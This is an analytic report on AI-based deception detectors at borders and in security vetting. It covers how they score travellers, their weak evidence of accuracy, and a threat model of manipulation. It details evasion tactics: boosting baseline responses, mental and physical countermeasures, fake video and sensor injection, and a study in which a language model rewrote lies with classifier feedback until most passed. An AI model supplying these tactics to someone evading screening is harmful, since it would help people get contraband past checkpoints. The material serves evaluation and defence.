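# Manipulation of AI Deception Detection in Security Screening, and the Controls Against It

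## How AI deception detection works at a checkpoint

An AI deception detector turns measurements of a person's behaviour, physiology or words into a score for how likely that person is to be lying or hiding something. Its predecessor is the polygraph, which records breathing, pulse, blood pressure and sweating while an examiner asks questions, and which has changed little since the 1920s. The newer systems use cameras, microphones or eye trackers instead of straps and cuffs. A machine-learning model, a program that developers fit to examples labelled "truthful" or "deceptive", replaces the examiner's reading of the charts. Border agencies in Europe and the United States have tried such systems on travellers, the Pentagon has tried them on its own personnel, and companies now offer them for screening airport workers and airline crews.

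These systems can fail because the signal is weak, because the model is poor, or because someone manipulates them. Manipulation is anything a person does on purpose to change a deception detector's result, whether by controlling the body, preparing answers or supplying false video or sound. Judging how much damage it does requires knowing the detector's ordinary error rate, because some liars would pass without manipulation. If a detector already passes a quarter of liars, only the other three quarters need manipulation to get through.

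### From the first question to the border guard

The European Union funded the research project iBorderCtrl from 2016 to 2019, and the project's pilot included every step of the process. A reporter went through the pilot in 2019, before crossing from Serbia into Hungary, for The Intercept's *We Tested Europe’s New Lie Detector for Travelers*.

Travellers in the pilot did the interview in advance, on their own computers. They uploaded an image of their passport, and an animated border guard asked for details such as their surname, citizenship and the purpose of their trip. They answered aloud while the webcam filmed their face and eyes. Software then converted the film into features, which are numbers describing details such as whether an eye is open or which way the head points. A model used these features to score each answer, and any answer whose score passed a set threshold was judged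 deceptive. The number of answers judged deceptive determined whether the traveller was rated medium or high risk.

At the end the traveller received a QR code. At the border a guard scanned it, took fingerprints, compared the face in the interview with the passport, and read a score out of 100 on a tablet. The traveller then got either clearance or a referral to a human officer or a physical search.

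The reporter answered every question honestly, but the system marked 4 of her 16 answers as false and gave her a score of 48. The Hungarian officer told her the result called for further checks, though nobody carried them out. She saw the details only after filing a request under European privacy law. Her case shows that a false alarm reaches the officer as a bare number and that the traveller would usually never learn of it, but one person's experience can't establish an error rate.

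The operator also has to choose the threshold, the score above which the system refers a traveler to an officer. Lowering it sends more liars to an officer, but also more honest people. Only a detector whose scores for liars and honest people don't overlap avoids this trade-off.

### What the sensors measure

The makers of a deception detector infer lying from other things it records, because lying has no physical sign of its own that a camera could capture. They make this inference in one of two ways.

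The more common approach infers deception from signs of stress and mental effort. Liars may fear discovery, they have to invent details and keep them consistent, and they may be monitoring their own behaviour. Any of this can change their pulse, vocal pitch or eye movements. But honest people show the same changes for other reasons. The National Academies' *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) gives the example of an examinee who worries about a false accusation. A traveller who is in pain or confused by the question might also trigger a false alarm, according to BusinessLIVE's *An AI deception detector at airports may confuse your confusion with suspicion* (2019). Liars and truth-tellers also both try to appear honest when an interview has real consequences. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik's *The politics of deceptive borders* (2019) gives this as one reason why reviews of the research find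 that the accuracy of lie detection from non-verbal behaviour is close to chance.

The other method tests for recognition. In a concealed information test, the examiner presents a relevant item (the target) among several similar but irrelevant ones (the baseline items) and checks whether the response to the target stands out. Suppose customs officers know that a courier hid a packet in a perfume box. They ask a suspect about a shoe, a book, a perfume box and a shampoo bottle. Someone who knows nothing about the packet should respond to all four in much the same way, while the courier should respond more strongly to the perfume box. General nervousness distorts the result less than it would in a test of stress, because the examiner compares each person's responses with one another and nervousness tends to raise all four together.

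A strong response to the perfume box is evidence only that the suspect recognizes it. An innocent suspect may have heard about the box from a newspaper or a careless officer, and a real courier may never have noticed where the packet went. The test is also harder to use at a checkpoint, because the examiner needs a detail that only a guilty person would know. Detectives investigating a known crime often have one, but a border guard facing a stranger usually doesn't, so most border systems look for signs of stress and effort instead.

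### Inside iBorderCtrl's detector

O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, who developed iBorderCtrl's detector, describe how it processes an answer in *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (2018). They built it around an older program called Silent Talker. Psychologists had long objected that no single gesture reveals a liar, so the developers fed many small movements into a neural network at once and trained it to find the combinations that went with lying.

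A webcam supplies 30 frames a second. Small neural networks locate the head and eyes in each frame, and others detect their state, such as whether the left eye is closed (1) or not (0). A channel is the record of one such state over time. The detector uses 38 channels, grouped into eyes, face, face angle and "other". According to Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik, the channels include left-eye blinks, increases in facial redness and the person's gender.

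The program summarises the 38 channels over a slot of one second, or 30 frames. It keeps a slot only where it has found the face and both eyes. A final network then gives each slot $s$ a score $d_s$ between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive), and the score for the question is the plain average over its $n$ valid slots:

$$D_q = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} d_s$$

An answer with a score of −0.05 or lower counts as truthful, and one with a score of +0.05 or higher counts as deceptive. An answer with a score in between, or without any valid slot, counts as "unknown".

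The "unknown" band covers only a twentieth of the whole scale, so a small shift in the average can change the verdict. Suppose a hypothetical answer has 200 valid slots, each scoring either +0.4 or −0.4. If 110 slots fall on the deceptive side, the average is +0.04 and the verdict is "unknown". If 115 do, the average is +0.06 and the detector classifies the answer as deceptive. The developers chose the cut-offs by hand, using data from the same experiment in which they tested the detector, which probably makes the results look slightly better than they should.

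They distinguish their "microgestures" from the psychologist Paul Ekman's micro-expressions, brief flashes of emotion that supposedly escape a liar's control. They argue that most of the research on micro-expressions is closer to a test of recognition than to lie detection, so it is weak support for using them at borders. They think Silent Talker needs no psychological theory of why a movement occurs. Minkin and Brandner (2024), in *Borderline decisions?*, nevertheless treat it as a micro-expression system, because the 2006 paper that introduced the program used Ekman's term and definition. Whichever label is right, if a detector does not rely on a theory, its test results are the only evidence that it works.

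### Counting the errors

A false negative is a deceptive person whom the detector passes. A false positive is an honest person whom it flags. The counts in this table are invented:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 deceptive people | 80 | 20 (false negatives) |
| 100 honest people | 30 (false positives) | 70 |

Here the false negative rate is 20% and the false positive rate is 30%. The detector classified 150 of 200 people correctly, so its overall accuracy is 75%. All three figures can change when the operator moves the threshold.

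For that reason researchers often also report the AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive case scores as more deceptive than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. To compute it, researchers compare every deceptive person's score with every honest person's, which makes 10,000 pairs in this example, and take the share of pairs in which the deceptive person scores higher, counting each tie as half. The AUC measures how well the scores separate the two groups before anyone has picked a threshold, so an airport can't use it alone to work out how many honest passengers it will stop.

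### The test on 32 people

O'Shea and colleagues tested their detector on 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with ordinary holiday items and answered 13 questions as themselves. The other 17 each received a false identity and an invented relative, and each suitcase held a forbidden item: seeds, soap powder representing drugs, or a test tube representing a biological hazard. The "border guard" was a still picture with a synthetic voice, and an unseen researcher clicked from one question to the next.

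The developers evaluated the detector in two ways. First, they pooled the slots from all the interviews, trained the network on most of them and tested it on the rest. Accuracy was 96.55% on truthful slots and 96.78% on deceptive ones. Second, they trained the network on 30 people and tested it on the remaining two, one truthful and one deceptive. They did this nine times with randomly chosen pairs, and average accuracy fell to 75.55% for the truthful people and 73.66% for the deceptive ones.

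The first result is almost no evidence of how the system would perform at a border, because the network had already trained on other moments from the same people's interviews. The numbers in the paper suggest that the overlap was extreme. The 448 video files yielded 86,586 slots, about 193 per file. If the one-second slots had not overlapped, answers to questions like "What is your family name?" would have averaged more than three minutes. The window must have slid forward in small steps (single-frame steps would put the average answer at about seven seconds), so neighbouring slots shared nearly all their frames. Since each volunteer belonged to either the truthful or the deceptive group, a network could do very well by recognising the person without detecting deception. The developers concede that this method builds some of the tested people's psychological properties into the model. Sánchez-Monedero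 and Dencik reject it altogether as a form of validation.

Every traveller at a border is new to the system, so the relevant accuracy figure is the one for unseen people, roughly 75%. This figure is very uncertain because it comes from at most 18 people. Accuracy ranged from 10% to 100% for the deceptive person in a pair and from 38% to 100% for the truthful person. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik calculate standard deviations of about 34 and 24 percentage points. With nine pairs, these give rough 95% ranges of 47% to 100% for deceptive people and 57% to 94% for truthful ones. The range for deceptive people includes 50%, which is what random guessing would achieve. Both ranges are probably too narrow, because the nine tests reused mostly the same training data. O'Shea and colleagues don't specify whether the percentage for each person counts whole answers or one-second slots.

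Seven of the ten women in the experiment were in the deceptive group, compared with ten of the 22 men. If gender was one of the 38 channels, the network could have used it to help classify participants, even though gender has nothing to do with lying.

The developers presented this as a first step with raw data and untuned networks. They expected a larger and more varied sample to improve accuracy on new people, and it may. The pilots in Hungary, Latvia and Greece could have provided some evidence, but Minkin and Brandner note that the project never disclosed their results, and a dispute over its internal documents went to the EU's courts. It is also not clear that 75% is better than what a border force already has. Minkin and Brandner cite research in which untrained people reached 54% and trained parole officers 76.7%.

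At 75% accuracy, the share of flagged travellers who are lying depends heavily on how many travellers lie. Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik apply the published rates to 1,000 travellers, of whom 50 are lying. The detector would flag about 37 of the liars and miss 13. It would also flag about 232 of the 950 honest travellers, so roughly six out of seven people sent for further questioning would have told the truth. If fewer than one in twenty travellers lie, honest travellers make up an even larger share of those flagged.

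### AVATAR at the Mexican border

AVATAR, a kiosk with an animated interviewer, has a longer public record at a working border post. Researchers at the University of Arizona built it with money from the US Department of Homeland Security. *Field Tests of an AVATAR Interviewing System for Trusted Traveler Applicants*, by Nunamaker, Golob and colleagues, describes two trials in Nogales, Arizona, which began in December 2011 and August 2012. The kiosk interviewed a total of 258 people applying for a fast-lane pass. It asked them mostly yes-or-no questions about their addresses, jobs, travel and past offences.

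The design allowed for cameras and eye tracking, but in these trials the software assessed only the voice. It compared each answer with the applicant's own baseline, so that someone who was nervous throughout would not stand out, and marked unusual answers in colour on an officer's tablet. In Scientific American's *Avatar Officer Installed at Arizona-Mexico Border Station*, Aaron Elkins, one of the developers, explained that the kiosk was meant to point the officer to answers worth a second question, not to show that someone was lying.

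In the second trial, the kiosk flagged 39% of answers yellow or red, about five per applicant. Yet these applicants had already passed checks against criminal, customs and terrorist databases, and officers reject few people at the interview stage. It seems much more likely that the kiosk was flagging the ordinary unevenness of speech than that such a carefully vetted group was evasive in two answers out of five. The trials can't settle this, since nobody knew which applicants had lied, and Nunamaker and colleagues left the accuracy of the flags to later studies. They wanted to learn whether a kiosk could conduct the interview at all, and it mostly could, although it sometimes registered "yes" as "no". They also found that flags did not differ significantly by citizenship or language. Some officers never looked at the tablet, and a few didn't know that it had an application for the results.

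The start-up Discern Science International later tried to sell AVATAR to airports. In the version BusinessLIVE described, travellers marked green would walk on and everyone else would be referred to a human guard. The company claimed an accuracy of 70% to 92%, according to Verdict. The Nogales trials neither support nor contradict that figure. Both AVATAR and iBorderCtrl have since quietly faded, according to Qubit's *Mesterséges intelligenciával felturbózott hazugságvizsgálót vetne be az amerikai hadügyminisztérium* (2026), a Hungarian summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

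### Systems on offer in late 2026

On 5 November 2026, SensAI Veritas (2026) announced Gateway, a product for checkpoints at borders, prisons, airports and other secure sites. An avatar or text interface asks questions and adapts them as it goes, while a single ordinary camera records signs of activity in the autonomic nervous system, which regulates functions such as heartbeat without conscious control. These signs include changes in blood flow and heart rate variability. Gateway uses rules set by the customer to route each person to routine clearance or further assessment, and an officer can overrule it.

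The company states that Gateway finds indicators of deception, concealed information and ill intent, but that these indicators are not proof of deception or wrongdoing. Its announcement contains no error rates. It also does not mention target and baseline items, so the phrase "concealed information" does not establish that Gateway runs a concealed information test. Biometric Update's *SensAI Veritas expands security screening platform with real-time risk analysis* points out that such bodily responses can come from stress or mental effort. Whether a camera can turn them into reliable risk indicators at scale remains an open question.

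The Israeli company Suspect Detection Systems is promoting a phone app called TruthAI for airline crews. The person being examined answers a series of questions by tapping the screen. A model analyses their bodily and cognitive responses, compares them with a large database and returns a result of suspect or not suspect. ynet reports a false positive rate of 4% and a false negative rate of 10%. These appear to be the company's own figures, and ynet names no test behind them. An earlier product, Cogito, used sensors that touched the body, and the company advertised it as "over 95 percent effective" at exposing guilty knowledge in about five minutes.

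If the TruthAI figures are right, an airline that screens 10,000 crew members will send about 400 honest ones for questioning. If one crew member in 10,000 has hostile intentions (an invented figure, and perhaps a high one), the same screening will include a single real case, which the app has a one-in-ten chance of missing. An operator might accept that many false alarms when the danger is a pilot who crashes the aircraft. But nobody outside the company seems to have checked the two percentages this calculation depends on.

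The Pentagon may turn out to be the largest buyer, although its statements about what it is buying are hard to reconcile. In 2023 its innovation unit asked industry for contact-free sensors, automated scoring and aids for examiners under the name Polygraph+ (Edwards, 2023, *DIU Seeks Commercial Tech to Help Automate Credibility Assessments*). The current version, Polygraph Next, is for vetting personnel and finding insider threats. Digital Trends' *The Pentagon wants an AI lie detector* reports that the department has asked for $6.42 million for it in fiscal 2027 and plans to spend about $30.3 million through 2031. Congress had not approved the request when Qubit wrote about it in late September.

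In July 2026 a Pentagon official told Defense News that AI-based analysis was a "force multiplier" for human investigators. Defense News obtained slides showing years of work on models to judge emotion and deceptive speech, including a plan for an avatar that would interview applicants for security clearances. When it then asked about criticism from scientists and lawyers, the agency in charge replied that its active research involved no generative AI, large language models, or analysis of micro-expressions or voices. The budget papers still include money for AI scoring algorithms.

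The two positions are compatible if the denial covers only chatbots and face reading. The agency did not rule out a model that scores pulse, breathing or skin temperature, and it did not address the older work on deceptive speech. The safest reading is that machine scoring of bodily signals remains in the plan, while the status of language analysis is unclear.

There is no published evidence that any of this is accurate. One slide listed a goal of 75% for software that interprets an interviewee's feelings, which is a different task from detecting lies. The Pentagon has also evaluated EyeDetect, a commercial test that tracks people's pupils and eye movements as they answer questions on a screen. Trials at the Defense Intelligence Agency had mixed results, according to Biometric Update's *Eye-movement deception detection studied as part of Pentagon’s vetting modernization*. The Pentagon then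 commissioned its own scoring algorithm and moved on to field trials.

More data will not necessarily help. The official who spoke to Defense News said that the models had learned mainly from laboratory studies with volunteers, who have far less to lose than someone whose career is at stake. Records of real polygraph examinations are another possible source, but the legal scholar Marion Oswald, whom Qubit cites, points out that nobody knows whether the examiners' verdicts were correct, so a model trained on them would also learn to reproduce the examiners' mistakes.

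## What counts as an attack on a deception detector

An act is manipulation if the person is trying to change the detector's result, even if the attempt fails. How much damage it does depends on the difference between the result the person got and the one they would have got without the attempt.

If a liar simply answers the questions and passes, that is an ordinary detector error rather than an attack. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) likewise excludes inaccuracy and other flaws that cause failures without an attacker. A traveller may also score differently when rested than after a ten-hour flight, which is natural variation unless someone arranged it.

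Honest people also try to look honest. This is manipulation when they do it to move the score, even if every word they say is true. Sitting up straight and speaking clearly isn't manipulation if the person would probably do the same for any official. Trying to look honest can also backfire. Honts, Amato and Gordon (2001), in *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test*, gave polygraph tests to 192 volunteers, half of whom had stolen an envelope containing a dollar. Nearly half of the innocent volunteers tried some tactic to look truthful, and they scored closer to "deceptive" than the other innocent volunteers. The tactics made no difference to the scores of the guilty. The volunteers chose whether to try anything, so nervousness may explain both the tactics and the worse scores of the innocent.

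The effect of manipulation can be smaller than it first appears. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite invented stories so that a classifier trained to detect lies would judge them true. After one rewrite, 53.8% of the lies passed. When the researchers asked the same model only to paraphrase the stories, without mentioning deception, 35.4% passed. Only the difference, about 18 percentage points, is the effect of trying to fool the classifier. A liar whose answers go through a translator might unintentionally get some of the benefit of paraphrasing.

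ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023) also defines an attack by intent, as a presentation to the sensor with the goal of interfering with the system. This international standard covers systems that recognise people by features such as faces and fingerprints. It adds that a system may be unable to distinguish an attack from a presentation that merely fails to follow the rules, and that automated attack detection can't infer a person's intent. A deception detector has the same limitation, since it can register that someone's gaze is unusually regular but can't determine the reason.

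### Two meanings of "countermeasure"

Lie-detection researchers call the examinee's tactics "countermeasures". Honts and colleagues apply the word to any "deliberate effort to defeat, distort or alter a polygraph test", which includes efforts by honest people. *Countermeasures and Eye Tracking Deception Detection* (Schuetzler, 2012), a plan for testing a screening kiosk, limits the word to the tactics of guilty people who want to appear innocent.

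In computer security, "countermeasure" means nearly the opposite. NIST's glossary defines one as something that reduces the vulnerability of an information system, and treats "security control" and "safeguard" as synonyms. A kiosk "with countermeasures" could therefore be one that someone has attacked or one that someone has protected. Schuetzler has to call the defender's response a "counter-countermeasure". From here on, "manipulation" means the examinee's act, whether or not the examinee is honest, and "control" means the defender's measure.

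### What the attacker wants

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can reach. Most people who attack a deception detector presumably want to pass, but some may settle for an inconclusive result. Honts and colleagues explain how an inconclusive result can arise in the comparison question test, the usual polygraph format in American criminal justice. The examiner compares responses to accusing questions with responses to other questions that should trouble an innocent person more. Someone who suppresses or enlarges every response may leave the examiner with no difference to score.

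How much an inconclusive result helps a traveller depends on the operator's rules. In AVATAR's airport version, an unclear score would have helped little, because only travellers with a green result avoided the guard. In the iBorderCtrl pilot, "unknown" answers would have helped the traveller if the risk rating left them out.

An attacker may also want to cause so many false alarms that staff stop taking the system seriously. NIST has a related category, the availability breakdown, in which an attacker deprives other people of reliable use of a system. True answers can be made to look like lies. When Pfründer and colleagues asked people to rewrite true stories so that they seemed deceptive, the classifier labeled 52.2% of them as lies. When the language model did the rewriting, the figure was only 4.2%.

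At a checkpoint, though, each traveller can set off only one alarm per interview, so flooding staff with alarms would require many accomplices, or access to something that all interviews share, such as the model. The extra alarms might not stand out. At iBorderCtrl's published error rates, the 1,000 travellers in the earlier example already set off about 270 alarms, most of them false, and twenty accomplices would add at most 20. With a detector that weak, staff may start to ignore the alarms even without an attack.

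### What the attacker knows and how often they can try

NIST sorts attacks by the attacker's knowledge. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its design and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows almost nothing but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A traveller who had read the published papers on iBorderCtrl would be a gray-box attacker, because they would know roughly what the camera measured but have no access to the trained network.

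Knowing even a little about a detector seems to affect what people try. In *Man vs. machine*, Proudfoot, Boyle and Schuetzler (2016) interviewed 191 students at a kiosk across two experiments. About two thirds of the students had first packed a fake bomb. In the second experiment, the kiosk explained beforehand that it would track eye movements and speech. 45% of these students reported using a tactic to appear truthful, compared with 25% in the first experiment, where nobody got an explanation. The informed students described ten kinds of tactic, five involving the eyes and two the voice. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for guilt and for the images shown, but the students came from separate experiments, so the explanation may not account for all of it. The researchers also recorded only what students said they had done and did not establish whether it worked.

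Repeated attempts help an attacker who gets feedback. Pfründer and colleagues let the language model rewrite each story up to ten times and showed it the classifier's verdict and confidence after every try. Its success rate at passing off lies as truth rose from 53.8% on the first try to 90.6% within ten tries. A traveller usually gets one try per trip and learns only whether a guard sends them for further checks, but someone with a copy of the software could practise in private. Practising on a similar product might also work, since NIST notes that attacks built on one model can work on another.

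### Where the attacker gets in

An attacker can interfere at any point between the traveller's body and the officer's decision. The opportunities depend heavily on whether the traveller is interviewed at a supervised kiosk or, as in the iBorderCtrl pilot, on their own computer.

| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Supervised kiosk | Interview at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Movement, breathing, tone of voice | Anyone can try; staff may notice something odd | Anyone can try; nobody is watching |
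| Content of answers | Story, wording, amount of detail | The traveller has to answer from memory | Notes, a helper or a chatbot can supply the words |
| Sensor | What the camera or microphone picks up (a presentation attack) | Staff may spot a mask or a screen | Only software can spot it |
| Data link | The signal behind the sensor (an injection attack) | The attacker needs access to the operator's equipment | The traveller controls the computer |
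| Model | Training examples, settings or code | The attacker needs an insider, a supplier or a break-in | The same |
| Officer | How the officer reads the score or acts on it | The traveller can talk to the officer at once | The traveller meets the officer later, at the border |

"Result" has a broader meaning in the last row, because a traveller who talks an officer out of a referral changes the outcome of the screening but not the score.

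According to ISO/IEC, the risk of interference at the sensor has limited the use of biometrics where the system's owner has no one present, especially over networks the owner doesn't control. NIST reports that in the second half of 2020 ID.me, a service that checked people's faces for US state employment agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks, some with masks or deepfakes. ID.me was checking identity, not honesty, but an interview at home relies on the same kind of camera and connection.

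In the iBorderCtrl pilot, the face check at the border could expose a stand-in, but it could not show whether the traveller had read the answers from a sheet of paper. Supervision at a kiosk also does little against manipulation that has no visible signs, such as mental effort.

### The difference from image recognition

Much of the vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from image recognition. In the standard adversarial example, an attacker changes the pixels in a photograph of a dog too slightly for anyone to notice, and the classifier labels it a cat. Anyone who looks at the photograph can see that the label is wrong. Mistakes on some kinds of text are just as easy to see. Kleinberg, Loconte and Verschuere describe an attack on a classifier that sorted film reviews as positive or negative in *Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025). The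 attack replaced words with rarer synonyms, such as "wonderful" with "tremendous". A reader can still tell that the reviewer liked the film, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 40.8%.

The true label for a traveller's answer is whether the traveller believes it, which nobody at the checkpoint can see. People who judge directly whether a statement is deceptive are right about 50% to 52% of the time, according to Kleinberg and colleagues. Researchers avoid this problem by creating the label themselves. Kleinberg's and Pfründer's teams both used a collection of stories for which some participants wrote about an event in their own lives and others invented a story from a summary of one. Screeners cannot create labels this way, and the National Academies consider it difficult in principle to establish whether a "no" in a screening interview is truthful.

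An operator therefore can't find successful manipulation just by reviewing the people who passed, because a recording of a successful liar shows only someone answering questions. Manipulation is easier to spot in phishing pages, which are fake websites that trick people into giving away passwords, because a reviewer can see that a page imitates a bank. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector that had marked 4,600 pages as uncertain. Researchers identified 100 adversarial examples among them.

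The hidden label also makes it harder to use a common control, adversarial training, in which developers add correctly labelled examples of attacks to the training data. Developers know the correct labels for volunteers they told to lie, but for real travellers they would have to find out later who was lying.

The attack itself differs as well. In the image example the dog stays the same and the picture of it is slightly false. A traveller who manages to slow their pulse really does have a slow pulse. The camera measures it correctly, and the error comes in the step from a calm pulse to an honest answer. (Fake video is closer to the image case, because a witness to the real interview could point out what is false.)

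A real liar also has no original text to stay close to, and can prepare a different story from the start. Pfründer and colleagues, by contrast, told their attackers to preserve the meaning of each story, had 349 other people check the rewrites, and discarded the 70 human-written ones that matched the original summary least.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a courier carries a suitcase for a friend without knowing that it contains drugs. When asked about forbidden goods, she says she has none. Under the definition Proudfoot and colleagues use, deception is a message that someone knowingly sends to create a false belief, so her answer is false but not deceptive, and she has not manipulated anything. At best, the detector could correctly report that she believes what she says, and the drugs would get through unless someone searched the bag. A smuggler who chose her for her ignorance has bypassed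 the detector without causing it to misread her.

The National Academies point out that people can also believe they are lying when they are stating a fact. For example, a courier might not know that his supplier cheated him by giving him soap powder instead of drugs. If he denies carrying drugs, a perfect detector will flag him, but the search will find nothing and the operator will record a false positive. Search results therefore don't reliably show who was lying.

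A smuggler who isn't asked about smuggling may not need to lie. Proudfoot and colleagues tested this with 43 of the students who had packed the fake bomb. The kiosk showed them only unrelated faces, objects and names, so they could truthfully say that they recognised none of them. Although they were concealing something, the detector could at best find that their answers were true. If such a person passes, the fault lies in the choice of questions. Judging by the published counts, 18 of the 43 still used some tactic to appear truthful, which is manipulation even though they had no need to lie. A traveller could also manipulate a system that adapts its questions, as SensAI Veritas says Gateway does, by wording answers to steer it away from a subject.

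An honest traveller who practises an even tone because he has read that the kiosk scores voices is manipulating the detector, even though he isn't deceiving anyone. He would not be manipulating it if he were only going over his dates and addresses to avoid a mistake, though the recordings might be identical. At best, the detector could show that his answers sound unusually even, which is no evidence of his intent and weak evidence, if any, that he lied.

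The same distinction applies to a traveller who has taken medicine for fear of flying. If she answers honestly and took it only for the flight, she is neither deceiving anyone nor manipulating the detector, however it affects her pulse. A smuggler who takes it for the same reason is deceptive, but any help it gives him with the detector is accidental. If he takes it to steady his responses in the interview, he is also manipulating the detector.

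It is unclear how much the medicine would affect the result. The National Academies found few studies of drugs and lie detection, all of which used undergraduates and mock crimes. In one early experiment, a tranquilliser made guilty people harder to detect with a concealed information test, but a later attempt to replicate it found no effect. That test measures recognition, so the results may not hold for a camera that measures general signs of stress. Such a camera could at best show that the traveller's responses were weak, as they would also be in someone who is naturally calm.

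## Deliberate control of the body, eyes and voice

A person can try to manipulate a deception detector by deliberately changing their posture, voice or gaze, or by using mental activity to affect their pulse or pupils. Most of the research on whether this works uses concealed information tests, which compare a person's responses to a target item and to baseline items. The person can spoil the comparison by responding more strongly to the baseline items or less strongly to the target.

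### How a baseline can hide a target

People differ widely in how much they sweat and how far their pupils widen, so researchers usually score a response against the same person's other responses:

$$z = \frac{x_{\text{target}} - \bar{x}}{s}$$

Here $x_{\text{target}}$ is the response to the target, $\bar{x}$ is the mean of all the person's responses, and $s$ is their standard deviation, which measures how far the responses typically lie from the mean. Suppose a camera records how far a suspect's pupils widen, in millimetres, at pictures of five objects, one of them the target. The figures are invented:

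| What the suspect does | Four baseline responses | Target response | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.30 | 2.0 |
| Responds twice as strongly to everything | 0.20, 0.24, 0.16, 0.20 | 0.60 | 2.0 |
| Halves the response to the target | 0.10, 0.12, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| Raises two baseline responses | 0.30, 0.30, 0.08, 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.8 |

Doubling every response, as general nervousness might, leaves the score unchanged. Halving the response to the target helps the suspect only a little, because the other four responses are so steady that even a small excess stands out. Raising two baseline responses helps far more, because the target is then only one of three large responses. Real measurements are noisier than these, so reducing the response to the target would probably work better in practice than it does in the table.

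The test can also be wrong when nobody interferes. An innocent suspect will respond most strongly to the target by chance in one question out of five. Examiners therefore ask several questions about different details and combine the scores.

AVATAR's voice analysis also relied on a personal baseline, so it has the same weak point. iBorderCtrl had no baseline items. To manipulate it, a traveller would have to find out which movements its network associated with honesty and then make them. Experiments on concealed information tests are only indirect evidence about such a detector.

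### What happened with the polygraph

The polygraph version of the test has the longest record, with mixed results. *Frequent Countermeasure Usage by Narcissistic Examinees in the Concealed Information Test* (Elaad and Zvi, 2019) reports that the first published study found no effect of manipulation on skin conductance, the measure of sweating. In another early experiment, manipulation lowered detection when people kept it up throughout the test, but raised it when they applied it only to the target. Later work fits the table above. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* (Ben-Shakhar, 2012) concludes that manipulation worked best when people created or enlarged responses to the baseline items. They could do this physically, by causing themselves mild pain, or mentally, for example by recalling an emotional memory. In two experiments, mental manipulation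 significantly reduced detection from skin conductance but had no measurable effect on detection from breathing. Ben-Shakhar thinks the mental kind may be the most harmful, because an examiner can't see it.

### A mock bomb at an automated kiosk

An automated kiosk has no cuffs or finger electrodes, so findings about the polygraph may not carry over. Twyman, Schuetzler and colleagues (2013) tested this in *A Systems Approach to Countermeasures in Credibility Assessment Interviews* with 175 business students at an American university. They excluded 18 who had failed checks on the set-up or not followed instructions, and analysed the other 157.

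The researchers randomly assigned the students to five groups of roughly equal size. One group packed a bag with harmless household items. The other four built a fake bomb, hid it among travel items and tried to carry it through a screening point to someone in a secure part of the building. They had been promised $20 if they succeeded without arousing suspicion.

Three of the four bomb-carrying groups first watched a video about the kiosk's sensors and ways to defeat them. The mental group learned a demanding mental task, meant to keep them too busy to react to anything on the screen, including the target item. The physical group learned to cause themselves mild pain at the baseline items, to raise the baseline against which the target was compared. The third group learned both tactics and also tried to control their movement, vocal pitch, facial expression and gaze directly.

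At the kiosk, an animated interviewer showed five slides, each with four pictures of banned items, and asked, "Are you carrying any of these items?" One slide included a picture resembling the bomb. The kiosk showed the set four times in changing order, so each student gave 20 answers. The bomb carriers had to lie in four of them. A depth camera tracked 20 points on the body, an eye tracker measured the pupils, and a microphone recorded the voice.

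The table shows how much more each guilty group's responses changed on the bomb slide than the innocent group's, in standard deviations of a person's own responses. The numbers in brackets are standard errors, the typical size of the chance error in each estimate.

| Group carrying the bomb | Pupil size | Body movement | Highest vocal pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 0.61 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.03) | 0.30 (0.12) |
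| Mental | 0.84 (0.12) | −0.10 (0.03) | 0.24 (0.13) |
| Physical | 0.64 (0.12) | −0.20 (0.03) | 0.35 (0.13) |
| Everything at once | 1.02 (0.12) | −0.06 (0.03) | 0.20 (0.13) |

The pupil results are the clearest. Twyman and colleagues had predicted that both tactics would shrink the pupil response, but neither did. The response was largest among students who tried everything at once. Because the groups were about the same size, the difference between any two of them has a standard error of about 0.12. The gap of 0.41 between this group and the students who used no manipulation is unlikely to be chance, though the mental group's gap of 0.22 might be. One plausible explanation is that people who are trying to control six things try hardest when the bomb appears, and mental effort widens the pupils.

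These differences between groups would not let a kiosk identify every bomb carrier. If the scores follow a bell curve, then for one showing of the slides an effect of 0.61 corresponds to an AUC of very roughly 0.65, and an effect of 1.02 to about 0.75. Averaging over four showings would raise both figures. Many of the students who used no manipulation would still have passed.

The bomb carriers also moved slightly less when the bomb appeared. People may freeze at a threat, or they may hold still because they believe that liars fidget, in which case the stillness is a failed attempt at manipulation. The physical group showed the largest effect, which makes sense if their tactic caused small movements at the baseline items, because extra movement there makes the drop at the bomb larger. The effects are small, though, and the standard errors are probably too low, because the analysis counted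 20 body points per slide as separate measurements even though points on the same body tend to move together.

The rise in vocal pitch was statistically significant in the group without manipulation and in the physical group, but not in the mental group or the group that tried everything. Twyman and colleagues took this as support for their prediction that mental manipulation defeats voice analysis, but the results are compatible with manipulation having no effect on the voice. The effect fell only from 0.30 to 0.24 in the mental group and to 0.20 in the group that tried everything, and both drops are smaller than one standard error. Even a drop that small can move an effect just below the cut-off for significance.

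The voice signal was weak even without manipulation. The researchers had tried three measures of pitch and kept the only one that differed significantly between the groups. Most of that difference came from the innocent students, whose highest pitch was about 0.25 standard deviations lower on the bomb slide than on the others. Among bomb carriers who used no manipulation, it was only about 0.06 standard deviations higher. A kiosk that compared these carriers with their own baselines would have detected almost no change in pitch.

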